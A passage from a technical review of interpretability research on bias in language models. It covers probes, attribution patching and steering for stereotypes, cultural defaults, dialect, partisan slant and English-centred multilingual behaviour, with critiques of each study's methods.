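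Researchers could run a more specific test with the expertise direction by measuring E in the realistic prompts that produced biased hiring, then setting it to the same value for every candidate. If this closed the hiring gap and equally large changes in random directions did not, assumed competence would be part of the cause.

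## Stereotypes, cultural defaults and dialect: where information sits and where it acts

Hidden states differed between the mortgage applicants in Tripathy and Buckmann's study, but the decisions were almost the same, so a model can hold information about a social group without using much of it. In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) looked for this gap by comparing the layers where stereotypes are easiest to read with the layers that most influence the answer.

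### Reading stereotypes from the middle layers

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on parallel questions in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish. The questions cover age, disability, gender identity, physical appearance, socioeconomic status and sexual orientation. In one, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab by phone, and the model has to say who was not comfortable using the phone. The text doesn't indicate who it was, so the correct answer is that it can't be determined. Llama chose the grandfather in English, Spanish and Dutch, and declined to choose only in Turkish. When the researchers added a sentence explaining that the grandson was struggling with the app, Llama answered correctly in every language except Dutch, where it still chose the grandfather.

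The researchers probed the models using questions whose text contradicts the stereotype. They followed each question once with the right answer and once with the stereotyped answer, and averaged the hidden states over the whole text. A probe at each layer then classified which answer the text contained. The probes were scored by F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and is about 0.5 for guessing here. Llama's best probe, at layer 15 of 32, scored 0.845. The best probes for Qwen and Gemma scored 0.894 and 0.899, both somewhere in layers 21 to 23.

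Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at about 0.5, so memorised examples cannot explain these scores. But shuffling the labels removes every useful cue at once, so it cannot show which cue the real probes used. Because the stereotyped answer was always wrong in these texts, a probe could have succeeded by detecting a conflict between the answer and the facts, without using any information about stereotypes. Wrong answers to questions with no social content would have been a useful comparison.

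### Attribution patching

To measure influence, Tumurchuluun and colleagues used a fast approximation to patching. Ordinary patching needs a new run of the model for every hidden state that it replaces. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating all the replacements at once from three passes through the model:

1. Run the model on a "clean" prompt, which should lead to the right answer, and store the hidden states.
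2. Run it on a "corrupted" prompt, which should lead to the stereotyped answer. Record the margin m, which is the logit of the right option minus the logit of its strongest competitor.
3. Work backwards through the second run to find the gradient of m, which gives the change in m for a small change in each number of each hidden state.

The estimate for layer ℓ is then a dot product:

attribution(ℓ) ≈ (gradient of m at h_ℓ corrupted) · (h_ℓ clean − h_ℓ corrupted)

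Suppose the gradient is (0.5, −1) and the clean state differs from the corrupted one by (2, −1). The attribution is 0.5 × 2 + (−1) × (−1) = 2, so patching in the clean state should raise the margin by about two logits.

In one comparison, the clean prompt contained the deciding fact and the corrupted prompt left it out. Attribution grew towards the end of all three models and peaked at the last layer. In Llama its average size there was 0.394, compared with 0.237 over all layers. The probe peaked earlier than attribution, by 53% of the model's depth in Llama, 48% in Gemma and 36% in Qwen.

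### Why the last layer would peak anyway

Since the readout uses only the last position's final hidden state, replacing that state with its clean version must produce the clean margin. If m is 3 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted one, patching the last layer changes it by exactly 4, whatever the prompts are about. Patching the last position at an earlier layer usually recovers less, because later layers still add information from the other positions, which remain corrupted. Nanda says of a similar experiment that the result after the final layer is obvious in advance. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, add that a late patch contains the clean results of every earlier layer, so it can restore an answer those layers computed.

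Patching all positions together would not make the peak more informative. An exact patch of all positions would change the margin by 4 at every layer, for the same reason that it could not locate the effect of gendered phrasing. Any rise towards the end would then come from the approximation, which assumes that the margin changes linearly. That assumption is poor when many nonlinear layers still have to process the change, and much better when only the readout remains. Nanda warns that the approximation works badly on whole hidden states, where Tumurchuluun and colleagues applied it, and says it works better on small pieces such as the output of one attention head.

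The two measures also overlap more than the distance between their peaks suggests. Attribution became detectable at layer 11 in Llama and layer 17 in Qwen and Gemma, in each case before the probes peaked. The researchers acknowledge that they compared only the peaks, but they also describe stereotype information as decodable for a third to half of the network before it shapes the output. The earlier onset of attribution contradicts that description.

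A fairer test would repeat the analysis on pairs of prompts without stereotypes and subtract the resulting curve from the original. It would also help to patch only what each layer adds to the hidden state, which would separate that layer's contribution from those of earlier layers. How easily information can be decoded can differ from how much it influences the output, as Belrose and colleagues found when they erased part-of-speech information from BERT, but the size of this difference for stereotypes is still unknown.

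### Removing one feature at a time

Tumurchuluun and colleagues also used four sets of sparse autoencoders to intervene directly. They picked out features that responded differently to a stereotyped answer ("grandfather") and its alternative ("grandson"). Of the 139 features with an available description, 123 matched the social category they were selected for. They then set one feature at a time to zero and measured the change in bias on a separate benchmark, in English, Spanish and Dutch.

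| Autoencoders | Model | Features removed | Average change in bias | Effects that reduced bias | Features stable across languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | 535 | −0.055 | 62.5% | 18% |
| Gemma-Scope | Gemma 2 9B | 744 | −0.016 | 58.1% | 6% |
| Qwen-Multi | Qwen3 8B | 702 | −0.0008 | 50.6% | 6% |
| Llama-Multi | Llama 3.1 8B | 499 | +0.0002 | 43.4% | 7% |

Removing a feature could increase or reduce bias. For disability, removing a feature increased bias by an average of 0.280 with Llama-Scope, reduced it by an average of 0.090 with Gemma-Scope and barely changed it with the other two. A feature that responds to a stereotype may help the model produce the stereotyped answer or avoid it.

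The first and last rows of the table describe the same model, so the difference between them must come from the autoencoders. Llama-Scope reconstructs each hidden state from 50 active features and Llama-Multi from more than 10,000, so removing one feature takes away far more in Llama-Scope. Its reconstruction is also likely to be less accurate, and some of the measured effect may come from that error unless the baseline included the same reconstruction.

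To decide whether a feature was stable across languages, the researchers used a ratio:

specificity = (standard deviation of its effects across languages) / (average size of its effects)

The researchers counted features that scored below 0.5 as stable and applied the same formula to social categories. Between 6 and 18% of features were stable across languages, and none were stable across social categories. The researchers conclude that stable effects are more common across languages than across social categories.

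Chance could produce much of this pattern. Suppose a feature has no real effect, so its results in the three languages are independent random noise of similar size. If the results are plotted as a point in three dimensions, the feature counts as stable when the point lies within about 25 degrees of the line where all three results are equal. Between 7 and 11% of directions meet this condition, depending on the formula used for the standard deviation. In three of the four sets, 6 or 7% of features were stable, no more than noise would produce. Only Llama-Scope's 18% is higher than that. With six categories instead of three languages, a feature with no real effect would pass less than 1% of the time, so the absence of category-stable features isn't surprising either.

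### Western defaults as mixed-up knowledge

Cultural defaults raise a similar question about where a bias arises. When a model gives a Western answer to a question about another culture, it may have blended the two cultures in its hidden states, or it may have the right information but fail to produce it. The remedy is more training data if the knowledge is blended or missing, and a better way of eliciting it if the model already has it.

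*Entangled in Representations* (Yu, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) looks for blending with a method called Culturescope. The model first answers a question, for example about popular holiday spots in Greece. At every layer, the researchers add up the hidden states of the nouns and verbs in the answer and patch the sum into a second prompt, which asks for a list of cultural knowledge. They then drop items that have little to do with the question. In the Greek example, the lists included Crete and Santorini, but also Istanbul.

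The study applied the method to 14 cultures in Llama 3.1 8B, Aya Expanse 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and calculated how much of one culture's distinctive knowledge also appeared for another. Let g be the number of times an item appears for a culture, and E the number expected if the item had no special link to any culture.

distinctiveness = max(0, g − E)² / E

flattening from culture t to culture s = the sum of t's distinctiveness over all items that are also distinctive of s

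If an item appears 30 times for China and the expected number is 10, its distinctiveness is (30 − 10)² / 10 = 40. If it also appears more often than expected for South Korea, the score from China to South Korea rises by 40.

The strongest links were mostly between neighbours, such as China and South Korea, or Iran and Azerbaijan. Links to the United States and Britain were weak because the score discounts knowledge that many cultures share. The score is therefore evidence of blending but not of Western dominance.

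Yu and colleagues used attention patterns and multiple-choice questions in which every wrong option was the right answer for some other culture. A question about family games in China might offer Monopoly or the Korean game Yutnori as wrong options. When one of the wrong options came from a "high-resource" culture, meaning one whose main language is well documented, Llama chose it 19% of the time, compared with 18% for each of the others. The figures were 18% and 16% for Aya, and 20% and 16% for Qwen. These differences are small, and the high-resource group is not exclusively Western, since it also includes Algeria, China, Iran and Mexico.

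In their conclusion, Yu and colleagues say that models represent less-documented cultures through dominant or neighbouring ones. But the least-documented cultures in the study, including Assam and Ethiopia, had the weakest links. They explain that the models have too little information about these cultures to blend them with others, and warn against mistaking the weak links for fairness. The formula also contributes to the result because it is a sum, and a culture with few items has few terms to add.

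### Western defaults as knowledge that stays unused

Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026) use mythology to reach a different conclusion in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*. They took 27 roles from a standard index of folklore motifs, such as the supreme sky god, and identified the figure who fills each role in ten traditions: Greek, Roman, Norse, Finnish, Ukrainian, Indian, Egyptian, Chinese, Japanese and Mesopotamian. This gave them 270 names with a known culture, apart from a few contested or missing cases. They ran three tests on 18 open models with 1.2 to 34 billion parameters.

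| Test | What the model receives | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | A name and a role, without the culture | 79% |
| Multiple choice | A culture, a role and ten names | 67% |
| Free answer | A culture and a role | 26% |

Guessing would score about 10% on the probe and multiple-choice tests. In every model, the most common outcome, at 51 to 76% of cases, was that the probe identified the culture but the model failed to give the name. Both failed in 10 to 33% of cases. The gap between the probe and the free answer was smaller in larger models, but no model family eliminated it. The researchers infer that the failure lies in the readout and that the hidden states are largely sound.

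But the probe and the free answer test different abilities. A person may recognise Ukko as a Finnish name and still be unable to name the Finnish sky god. The probe uses hidden states from a sentence that already contains the name, and the multiple-choice test also supplies it. Only the free answer requires the model to recall it. High recognition with poor recall therefore doesn't show that the hidden states contained the name when the model answered. Spelling is also a strong clue, since a classifier given only the names' letters reached 60%.

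The layer-by-layer evidence has the same problem as the stereotype evidence. Patching had its largest effect on which culture's name the model preferred at a median depth of 89%, and the correct name appeared in the readout only in the last 12% of layers. But late patches have a built-in advantage, and the ordinary readout recovers very little from early states in general, so both results could occur even if nothing suppressed the name.

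The errors do not fit a simple Western default either. When a model answered all five wordings of a question wrongly, its five answers began with the same word only 1.1% of the time. Chelombitko and colleagues describe the wrong answers as refusals, hedges or other figures from the correct tradition. Substitution was clearest for Rome, where 49% of multiple-choice errors were the Greek counterpart, compared with about 11% expected if errors were spread evenly.

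The language of the question also mattered. English questions worked better for Greek mythology, by 24 percentage points, and for Egyptian mythology, by 18. Chinese questions worked better for Chinese mythology, by 7 points, and Finnish questions for Finnish mythology, by 6. Accepting a correct answer in either language recovered about a third more names than the better language alone. The model could therefore produce some names when asked in one language but not the other, which is stronger evidence of unused knowledge than the probe provides.

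### Telling missing knowledge from unused knowledge

Chelombitko and colleagues suggest that both mechanisms may operate in the same model, and that the two studies differ because one covers everyday life and the other a closed list of names. The difference in methods matters more. Culturescope reads a hidden state by having the model write a list, so if models tend to lose cultural detail while writing, the lists will look blended even when the hidden states are not. The mythology probe has the opposite weakness, because it can find a cultural distinction that the model cannot use.

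Researchers could distinguish between the two accounts by strengthening a culture's representation without supplying the answer. For example, they could build a Finnish direction from texts about food and geography, which would not supply any gods' names, and steer along it while the model answers questions about Finnish gods. If the model then gave more correct names, it must already have known them. If a direction for another country worked just as well, the improvement would have nothing to do with Finnish knowledge. If the model still failed, the names might be missing, or the direction might be poor. Further training on Finnish texts could then show whether the model had lacked the names.

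The closest experiment supports the view that models contain cultural knowledge they don't use by default. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) selected the autoencoder features that best distinguish statements about 22 countries and combined them into a steering vector for each country. Without steering, about 60% of responses to creative writing prompts that named no country were closest to the American or British pattern of features. They then compared steering with the plain prompt "I am from" followed by the country. On Gemma 2 9B, two language models acting as judges rated the steered text more faithful to the culture in 48% of comparisons and less faithful in 24%. They rated its cultural references rarer in 53% and more common in 17%.

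The benefit varied between cultures, and the judges may be biased. Because they rated style and content instead of checking answers against a list, the experiment is also a weaker test of accuracy than the mythology questions could be. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) found a related effect with prompts alone. Naming the culture improved localised answers by more than 10% in most of the models tested. Models evidently contain more information about many cultures than their default answers show, but this is weak evidence about places such as Assam, where Yu and colleagues suspect the knowledge is missing.

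### How much of the lean comes from the survey

Another common way to measure a Western lean is to give models a survey of human values. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) asked 12 models ten questions from international surveys, on subjects such as trust, religion, abortion and national pride. They placed the answers on a map of 88 countries with two axes. One axis runs from survival to self-expression values, and the other from traditional to secular values.

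Ten models answered enough questions to have a position, and all ten, including four from Chinese developers, fell in the self-expression half, where Western countries tend to be. Their exact positions were much less reliable. Changing the system prompt's tone from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries.

Nguyen and Ahmad compared this instability with the differences between models:

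noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across random seeds + spread across prompt wordings) / (spread across models)

The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 model-question pairs (42%). In those cases, the instrument can't reliably distinguish between models. This is consistent with the lean that the models share, because the denominator is the difference between models, which shrinks when they agree. Models that all gave the same Western answers would have a very high ratio.

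Wording also affected the ratio. For a question about religion, changing "the role of God" back to the original survey's "How important is God" reduced the median ratio from 1.45 to 0.95. Two models, including AceGPT, an Arabic model, had no position on the map because they refused some questions. The researchers therefore attribute the Western lean less to training data than to how people have administered the survey. Their evidence does not settle this, because they asked every question in English and cannot say where the Chinese and Arabic models would have landed in other languages.

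This instability complicates the search for an internal cause, because a shift of two map units may reflect the tone of the prompt. Values and knowledge may also need separate explanations. A model could name the right Finnish god and still give typically American answers about trust, so a direction that corrects one need not affect the other.

### A dialect that stays close and still costs accuracy

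In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) found that a model can treat two texts differently even when their hidden states are similar, though researchers often assume otherwise. Yang compared reasoning problems in standard American English with the same problems in African American English, across nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. For comparison, Yang also translated the problems into other languages and added noise such as swapped or missing letters.

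Of these rewrites, the African American English versions had the highest cosine similarity to the originals at the last layer. But accuracy fell most on them, by 3.09 percentage points on average, compared with 0.04 to 1.23 points for noise and translation. If distance from standard English caused the errors, the African American English versions should have lost the least accuracy.

Cosine similarity can miss a difference that matters because it summarises thousands of dimensions in one number. Two hidden states of equal length with a cosine of 0.99 still differ by about 14% of their length. If most of that difference lies along a direction that later processing uses, it can change the answer, while a larger difference along other directions may have no effect. Yang also averaged the hidden states over all the words in a text, which can hide a large change at one important word.

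The hidden state still contains some information about dialect when the model answers. A probe on the hidden state at that step identified the dialect with at least 99% accuracy in all nine models. The hidden states for the dialects were close together, but the probe could easily tell them apart because it needs only a small, consistent difference.

Yang tested one possible cause, the way models split text into tokens. Tokenisers tend to break African American English into more pieces, so Yang split the text in both dialects into single characters. The accuracy gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant overall change, and probes could still identify the dialect at least 86% of the time. The way text is tokenised when a model answers therefore does not explain the gap, although tokenisation may have affected what the models learned in training.

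Other measurements suggest that training is involved. The base models predicted African American English less well, with an average loss 0.56 nats higher per token (a nat is a unit of surprise based on natural logarithms). Yang also compared gradients, the changes to a model's weights that each text would cause in training. The gradients for the two dialect versions of the same problem had an average cosine similarity of 0.35, lower than the 0.57 for unrelated problems in standard English. Dropping 15% of the letters had a similar effect on the gradients (0.36) but reduced accuracy less, so gradient similarity does not predict the errors either.

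Yang did not train any models or edit their hidden states, and describes the work as mostly observational. Researchers could next shift the hidden state of each African American English problem to the standard English average along the probe's direction, with equally large random changes as a control, and measure how much of the 3.09-point loss this recovers.

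## Partisan slant

Members of Congress have known parties and public voting records, which provide political labels that do not depend on any language model. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used party labels to find a direction in Llama 3.1 8B that separates Republican from Democratic text. Tam then steered the model along this direction and also tried removing it, whereas Yang probed for dialect without editing any hidden states.

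### A direction from congressional tweets

Tam gave the tuned version of Llama 190,491 tweets that sitting members of Congress posted between 2016 and 2023, and trained a probe at each of the 32 layers to predict the member's party from the hidden state of the tweet's last token. The probes were weak in the first five layers, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.70. The AUROC passed 0.92 at layer 14 and was about 0.945 at the last layer.

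For steering, Tam chose layer 18, where the direction was stable and many later layers remained to process any change. The probe at that layer had a cross-validated AUROC of 0.935. Democratic tweets had an average projection of −0.086 and Republican tweets 0.080, a gap of nearly two standard deviations. Tam does not mention keeping each politician's tweets entirely in either the training or the test data, so the probe may partly have learned individual writing habits.

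The difference in means at the same layer had an AUROC of only 0.715. Tam concludes that partisanship occupies several dimensions, but the probe's weights also form a single direction, which separates the parties well. The two results do show that the probe's direction differs from the difference in means, so removing only the probe's direction leaves some of the gap between the party averages, as each round of iterative nullspace projection did for gender.

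### Steering towards either party

Tam steered Llama on 150 prompts about contested issues by moving the hidden state 15 to 30% of its length along the direction. In separate runs, Tam ablated the direction. The table paraphrases the results for five prompts.

| Prompt | Steered left | Steered right | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare for All would | Give everyone fairer, fuller cover | Be a nightmare for taxpayers | Be a step back for patient care |
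| Raising the minimum wage to $15 would | Bring workers long-term benefits | Cost the average family $1,200 a year | Help low-paid workers but risk jobs |
| Repealing Obamacare would | Be reckless | Raise costs for sick people | Cause a public health crisis |
| Packing the Supreme Court would be | A grave threat to democracy | A power grab by Trump, though constitutional | A disaster for democracy |
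| Bernie Sanders represents | The party's progressive wing | The radical left | Vermont in the Senate |

The completions about Medicare, the minimum wage and Sanders were as expected. On Obamacare, both pushes produced opposition to repeal, which is the Democratic position. On the Supreme Court, the leftward push produced an attack on adding seats, an idea more popular among Democrats than Republicans.

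Steering also made the model attribute invented statements to real people, including a Republican congressman and Barack Obama. It even changed the answers to some questions with no party content. When asked where to move, the model suggested Portland and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City and Omaha when steered right. Its advice on cars and home energy hardly changed.

A random disturbance would be unlikely to produce cities that suit each party, so the direction probably carries partisan meaning. But Tam gives examples instead of ratings for all 150 prompts, reports no comparison with random directions, and does not show the unsteered completions.

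The missing baseline matters most for ablation. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026), a follow-up on the same model, reports that the unmodified Llama completed "Medicare for All would" with a neutral description of the policy. If the prompts had the same format in both studies, removing the partisan direction made that answer more slanted.

### Voting records and separate political dimensions

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, had already used a finer label than party: a score that political scientists compute for each politician from roll-call votes, running from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). They prompted three chat models with 7 billion parameters to write a statement as each of 552 politicians, and trained a probe on the output of every attention head to predict the politician's score. Probes on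 the best heads predicted the scores of held-out politicians with a rank correlation of about 0.85, compared with about 0.15 when the scores were shuffled.

Since the models might have memorised the scores, Kim and colleagues also prompted them to write as each of 400 news outlets. The probes were not retrained, and their predictions correlated with analysts' ratings of the outlets' slant at 0.72 to 0.80.

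They then steered the most predictive heads while the models wrote essays on nine issues, and GPT-4o rated the essays' slant. On a sample of 21 essays, its ratings agreed closely with those of a politically balanced group of ten people. When the researchers steered at least 64 heads, the correlation between steering strength and slant was 0.61 in Llama 2 and just under 0.4 in Mistral and Vicuna. Steering the later layers had almost no effect, which suggests that the directions do more than raise the logits of partisan words.

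A single left–right direction may mix several kinds of politics. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built separate directions for economic, diplomatic, civil and social questions in eight models, using left- and right-leaning statements that GPT-4o wrote about 970 news events. In Llama 3 8B, the directions for economic equality, a left-wing position, and civil authority, a right-wing one, had a cosine of 0.85 at layer 8 and −0.17 at layer 28.

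The early overlap may have little to do with politics, because the left- and right-leaning economic statements had almost the same hidden states in the early layers. These cosines also come from principal components, the least accurate of the three methods tested. Probes for separate dimensions classified unfamiliar statements better than a single left–right probe did, which is a more useful result. *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2025) also found that directions based on politicians' voting scores worked well for detecting political bias but less well for simulating voters.

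### The text, the user and the model

A partisan direction might encode the politics of the text the model is reading or writing, the politics the model attributes to its user, or the model's own default lean, meaning the side its outputs favour when nobody has asked it to take one.

The probing experiments measure the political slant of the text. Tam used politicians' tweets, Kim and colleagues told the model which politician or outlet to imitate, and Hu and colleagues used statements written for one side. The clearest evidence comes from an essay on immigration that Kim and colleagues had Mistral write without asking for a viewpoint. The probe's reading was liberal where the essay gave the case for immigration and conservative where it gave the case against. Neither the user nor the model's default lean changed during the essay, so the reading must have followed the text.

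Tam describes the direction as part of how models represent their users, and warns that a model may reflect a user's politics back at them. Models may well be able to guess those politics, judging by the title of *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026). But the steering prompts contained no information about a user. To test the idea directly, one could ask the same neutral question after conversations with Democratic and Republican users, compare the projections onto the direction, and check whether equalising the projections also equalised the answers. Fuentes and Mueller did the first half of this for assumed competence.

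None of this explains why a model leans to one side by default. A model has to represent both sides' politics to write a speech for either, so even a perfectly balanced model would have a partisan direction, and steering along it would still shift the model's output.

Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) show in *Persona Perspectives* how far a view that a model represents can differ from its default. They told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican, and measured where 9,493 common words fell on a liberal–conservative direction and a good–bad direction. Words closer to the instructed side were also closer to "good", with a correlation of 0.75 for the liberal instruction and 0.79 for the conservative one. With no instruction the correlation was 0.02, so the model could represent either side's judgements without linking "good" to one party by default.

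### What would explain a default lean

To explain a lean by a position on the direction v, researchers need to know where the centre is. One reasonable choice is the midpoint between left- and right-leaning texts in the same format as the neutral prompts:

c = (average projection of left texts + average projection of right texts) / 2

offset = (average projection of neutral prompts) − c

The explanation then makes three predictions:

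1. Neutral prompts have an offset towards the side that the outputs favour.
2. The size of the offset predicts the size of the slant, across prompts or across models.
3. Recentring the hidden states, by resetting their projection to c, removes the slant. Equally large changes in random directions do not, and the model can still argue for either side when asked.

Tam's follow-up comes closest to testing the first two. It projected 84 prompts, on topics from abortion to cooking steak, onto the direction derived from the tweets. Their average projection in the tuned Llama was 0.169, which is further to the Republican side than the average Republican tweet. But Tam describes the answers as balanced on every prompt, so the slant that the offset predicted did not appear in the text.

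Tam argues that the offset has little to do with policy. Five autoencoder features with recognisable policy content were inactive on all 84 prompts. A feature for formal, itemised writing contributed about 0.03, and a constant in the autoencoder contributed 0.114. Tam takes this constant to be the average position of congressional tweets, but the tweets lie at −0.086 and 0.080, so their average cannot be 0.114. The constant is also the same for every text, so it cannot explain why the prompts lie further right than the tweets. The difference in format between prompts and tweets could still explain this, in which case the midpoint of the tweets is the wrong centre for the prompts.

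The follow-up also compared the tuned model with its base version. The base model often took a side, calling abortion access "a right, not a privilege" and Medicare for All a disaster. Steering along single policy features changed the base model's text but left the tuned model's answers balanced. Tam concludes that post-training cut the link between the partisan direction and the output. The evidence better supports a weakened link, because steering along the whole direction changed the tuned model's answers in the earlier study. At the highest strength in the follow-up, the policy features moved the partisan score by about 1.3 to 1.5, whereas the whole direction moved it by 12.

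Kim and colleagues found a similar mismatch. When their three models wrote essays with no assigned viewpoint, the probes gave average readings slightly to the right, from 0.05 to 0.14. But GPT-4o rated the models' unsteered statements on the same nine issues as somewhat liberal. The comparison is loose because the prompts differed, with those for the statements ending in "I believe that".

Others have tried to remove the lean directly. *Steering Towards Fairness* (2025) builds steering vectors from opposed versions of statements in the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on an economic left–right axis and a social libertarian–authoritarian axis. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) extends this approach by aligning other languages' hidden states with English ones to find a shared neutral subspace. Both count a score closer to zero as success. But steering could also bring the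 score closer to zero by making the answers more random, and a vector built from the questionnaire may not affect ordinary writing. A score closer to zero also does not show that an offset along the steering direction caused the original lean.

Nobody appears to have confirmed all three predictions for one model. The lean may not lie along the partisan direction. Kozlowski and colleagues trained a probe to separate true from false statements on uncontroversial subjects, then applied it to disputed political claims. With no persona, the probe assigned a median 86% probability of being true to the claims they expected liberals to endorse, and Llama's own answers also tended to support liberal positions. Under the conservative persona, the median fell well below 50%. A default lean could therefore come from which claims the model treats as true. But the topics included climate change and election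 fraud, where the evidence favours one side, so some of the apparent lean is accuracy. The researchers did not test whether changing the probe's reading would change the model's answers.

### How large and how stable the slant is

Models usually score on the left in political questionnaires. In *The Hidden Bias* (2025), every model tested scored as economically left and socially libertarian on the Political Compass. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven models in 14 languages with 11 variations of the prompt, and found that the left-libertarian lean was stronger in larger models and strongest in English.

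Such tests require a model to agree or disagree. Tam points out that this prevents it from replying that there are arguments on both sides, which is how Llama replied when it could answer freely. The slant may therefore exist in forced answers but be nearly absent from open ones.

Other studies found a small or inconsistent lean. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), models gave much the same answers by default as when told to be centrists, which put them near the middle of the compass. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) asked 42 models to vote on 1,221 measures as members of the House of Representatives, and compared them with 1,327 real legislators. The models were spread across nearly the whole gap between the parties. GPT 5.4 was among the most conservative and Llama 3.2 1B among the most liberal, which does not fit the pattern of larger models leaning further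 left. However, the prompt told the models to pretend to be politicians, which may have affected their votes.

The language of the prompt can affect slant more than the choice of model does. In *Clash of Languages* (2026), 11 models wrote neutral passages and passages for each of two opposed sides, on 14 topics in 16 languages. The paper located each model's neutral passages on an axis between its passages for the two sides. On every topic, this position varied more between languages than between models, by a median factor of 3.4. A correction calibrated on English prompts could therefore leave the same model off centre in another language.

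## Defaulting to English in multilingual models

Language models sometimes answer in a different language from the prompt's. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) describes this fault, known as language confusion, as replying in a language the user did not request or switching language partway through. The fault is more common for languages with little training data, and models trained mainly on English usually switch to English.

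### How often models switch

Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, gave the tuned version of Llama 3 8B prompts in 15 languages and measured the share of replies in which every line was in the prompt's language. The average was 36.5%, with a range from 99.5% for English to 8% for Hindi, and Spanish at 73%. A version with further training on multilingual instructions averaged 96.8%. A single token often determined whether the original model stayed in the prompt's language. When the researchers replaced its first token in the wrong language with the multilingual version's choice, its average rose to 68.9%.

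Larger models have the same problem. *LinguaMap* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt et al., 2026) tested Qwen3 32B on MMLU exam questions in several languages. The model replied in the question's language 45% of the time when the whole prompt was in that language, and 8% of the time when the instructions were in English. Its accuracy was higher with English instructions (60.5% against 51.8%), so it had not misunderstood the questions. The 8% is harder to call a bias, because someone who writes instructions in English may well want an answer in English.

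*Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) reports that models also reason mostly in English, even when the question is in another language. Starting the reasoning with a word such as the French "D'accord" kept it in the question's language for ten languages, but not for Swahili.

Some models default to a language other than English. *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025) found that after Qwen2 was trained to forget certain material, it gave most of its answers in Chinese, whatever the language of the question. Llama 2 did not switch languages after the same training.

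A reply can also be in the right language and still read like a translation. *Do Large Language Models Have an English Accent?* (2024) introduced measures of how natural a model's vocabulary and grammar are, and applied them to English, French and Chinese. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (Valentini, Wright and colleagues, 2026) trained classifiers to tell original human writing from human translations, then applied them to text by Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. The models' writing showed signs of translation in all five languages tested, including English, so the classifiers must partly respond to machine writing in general. But the signs were stronger in German, Spanish, Greek and Pashto than in English.

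This could mean that the models translate internally from English, or only that they learned from translated text. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) notes that developers often build multilingual datasets by translating English ones. (Wording is also a separate matter from cultural defaults, since a model could name the right Finnish god in stilted Finnish.)

### English words in the middle layers

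In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) found support for the idea of internal translation. They studied Llama 2, whose training data was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. They mainly used the logit lens, which applies the model's readout to hidden states from earlier layers as if they came from the last layer.

In one task, the prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then the French word "fleur" for the model to translate. The researchers chose words that are a single token in both Chinese and English so they could compare the two probabilities directly. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, neither word had a notably high probability in the first 40. From layer 41 to 70, the English word "flower" was more likely than the Chinese word, although the prompt contained no English. The Chinese word overtook it only in the last ten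 layers. The same pattern appeared when the model had to fill in a missing word in a Chinese sentence. When it only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of the Chinese word rose alongside that of the English word.

Wendler and colleagues did not conclude that the model translates into English and back. They proposed that the middle layers work with concepts that belong to no language but lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones. The argument depends on how little of a hidden state the logit lens uses. Leaving aside the rescaling before the readout, the comparison between the two words comes down to one dot product:

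log( p(English word) / p(Chinese word) ) = h · (w_English − w_Chinese)

Here w is the readout's vector of weights for each word. If the dot product is 3, the English word is about 20 times as likely, even if almost all of h points in other directions. A small component towards English can therefore make the model appear to have switched to English completely. Wendler and colleagues measured how closely h aligns with the readout's vectors as a whole, on a scale where those vectors themselves average about 100%. The figure stayed near 20% until layer 70, then rose to 30% as Chinese became the more likely language. So in most layers, much of the hidden state has little to do with the next word in any language.

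### Thinking in English or in concepts near English

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argued for a stronger role for English. They had four models write sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and used the logit lens to check whether an English equivalent of each word had appeared in earlier layers. In Mandarin, an English equivalent had appeared for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B and 41% in Aya 23 35B, the most multilingual of the four. English equivalents often appeared for nouns and verbs, but in Aya and Llama they rarely appeared for words such as "the" and "in".

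They also steered the models towards topics such as animals. Steering vectors built from English sentences worked better than vectors built from sentences in the output language, which they took as evidence that the models choose topic words in English. But a topic vector may be cleaner when the word is a single token, and in Mixtral, one of the four models, the words in the dataset averaged 1.3 tokens in English and 3.5 in Mandarin. Vectors for the same topic in different languages also had cosine similarities of about 0.8, so they pointed in similar directions.

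A shared concept space nearer to English would also produce most of these results. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) sets out both views and describes evidence for a shared space "scaffolded" by the main training language, usually English. *Separating Syntax from Language* cites patching experiments in which researchers changed an answer's language and its concept independently.

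Recent evidence from speech supports the same conclusion. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) decoded the middle layers of a model that takes audio input. Although the recordings and prompts were in English, 38.5% of the top words were Chinese and 52.6% were English. The Chinese words would be unexpected if the model simply represented everything in English. A concept that lies close to the words for it in several languages could decode to any of them.

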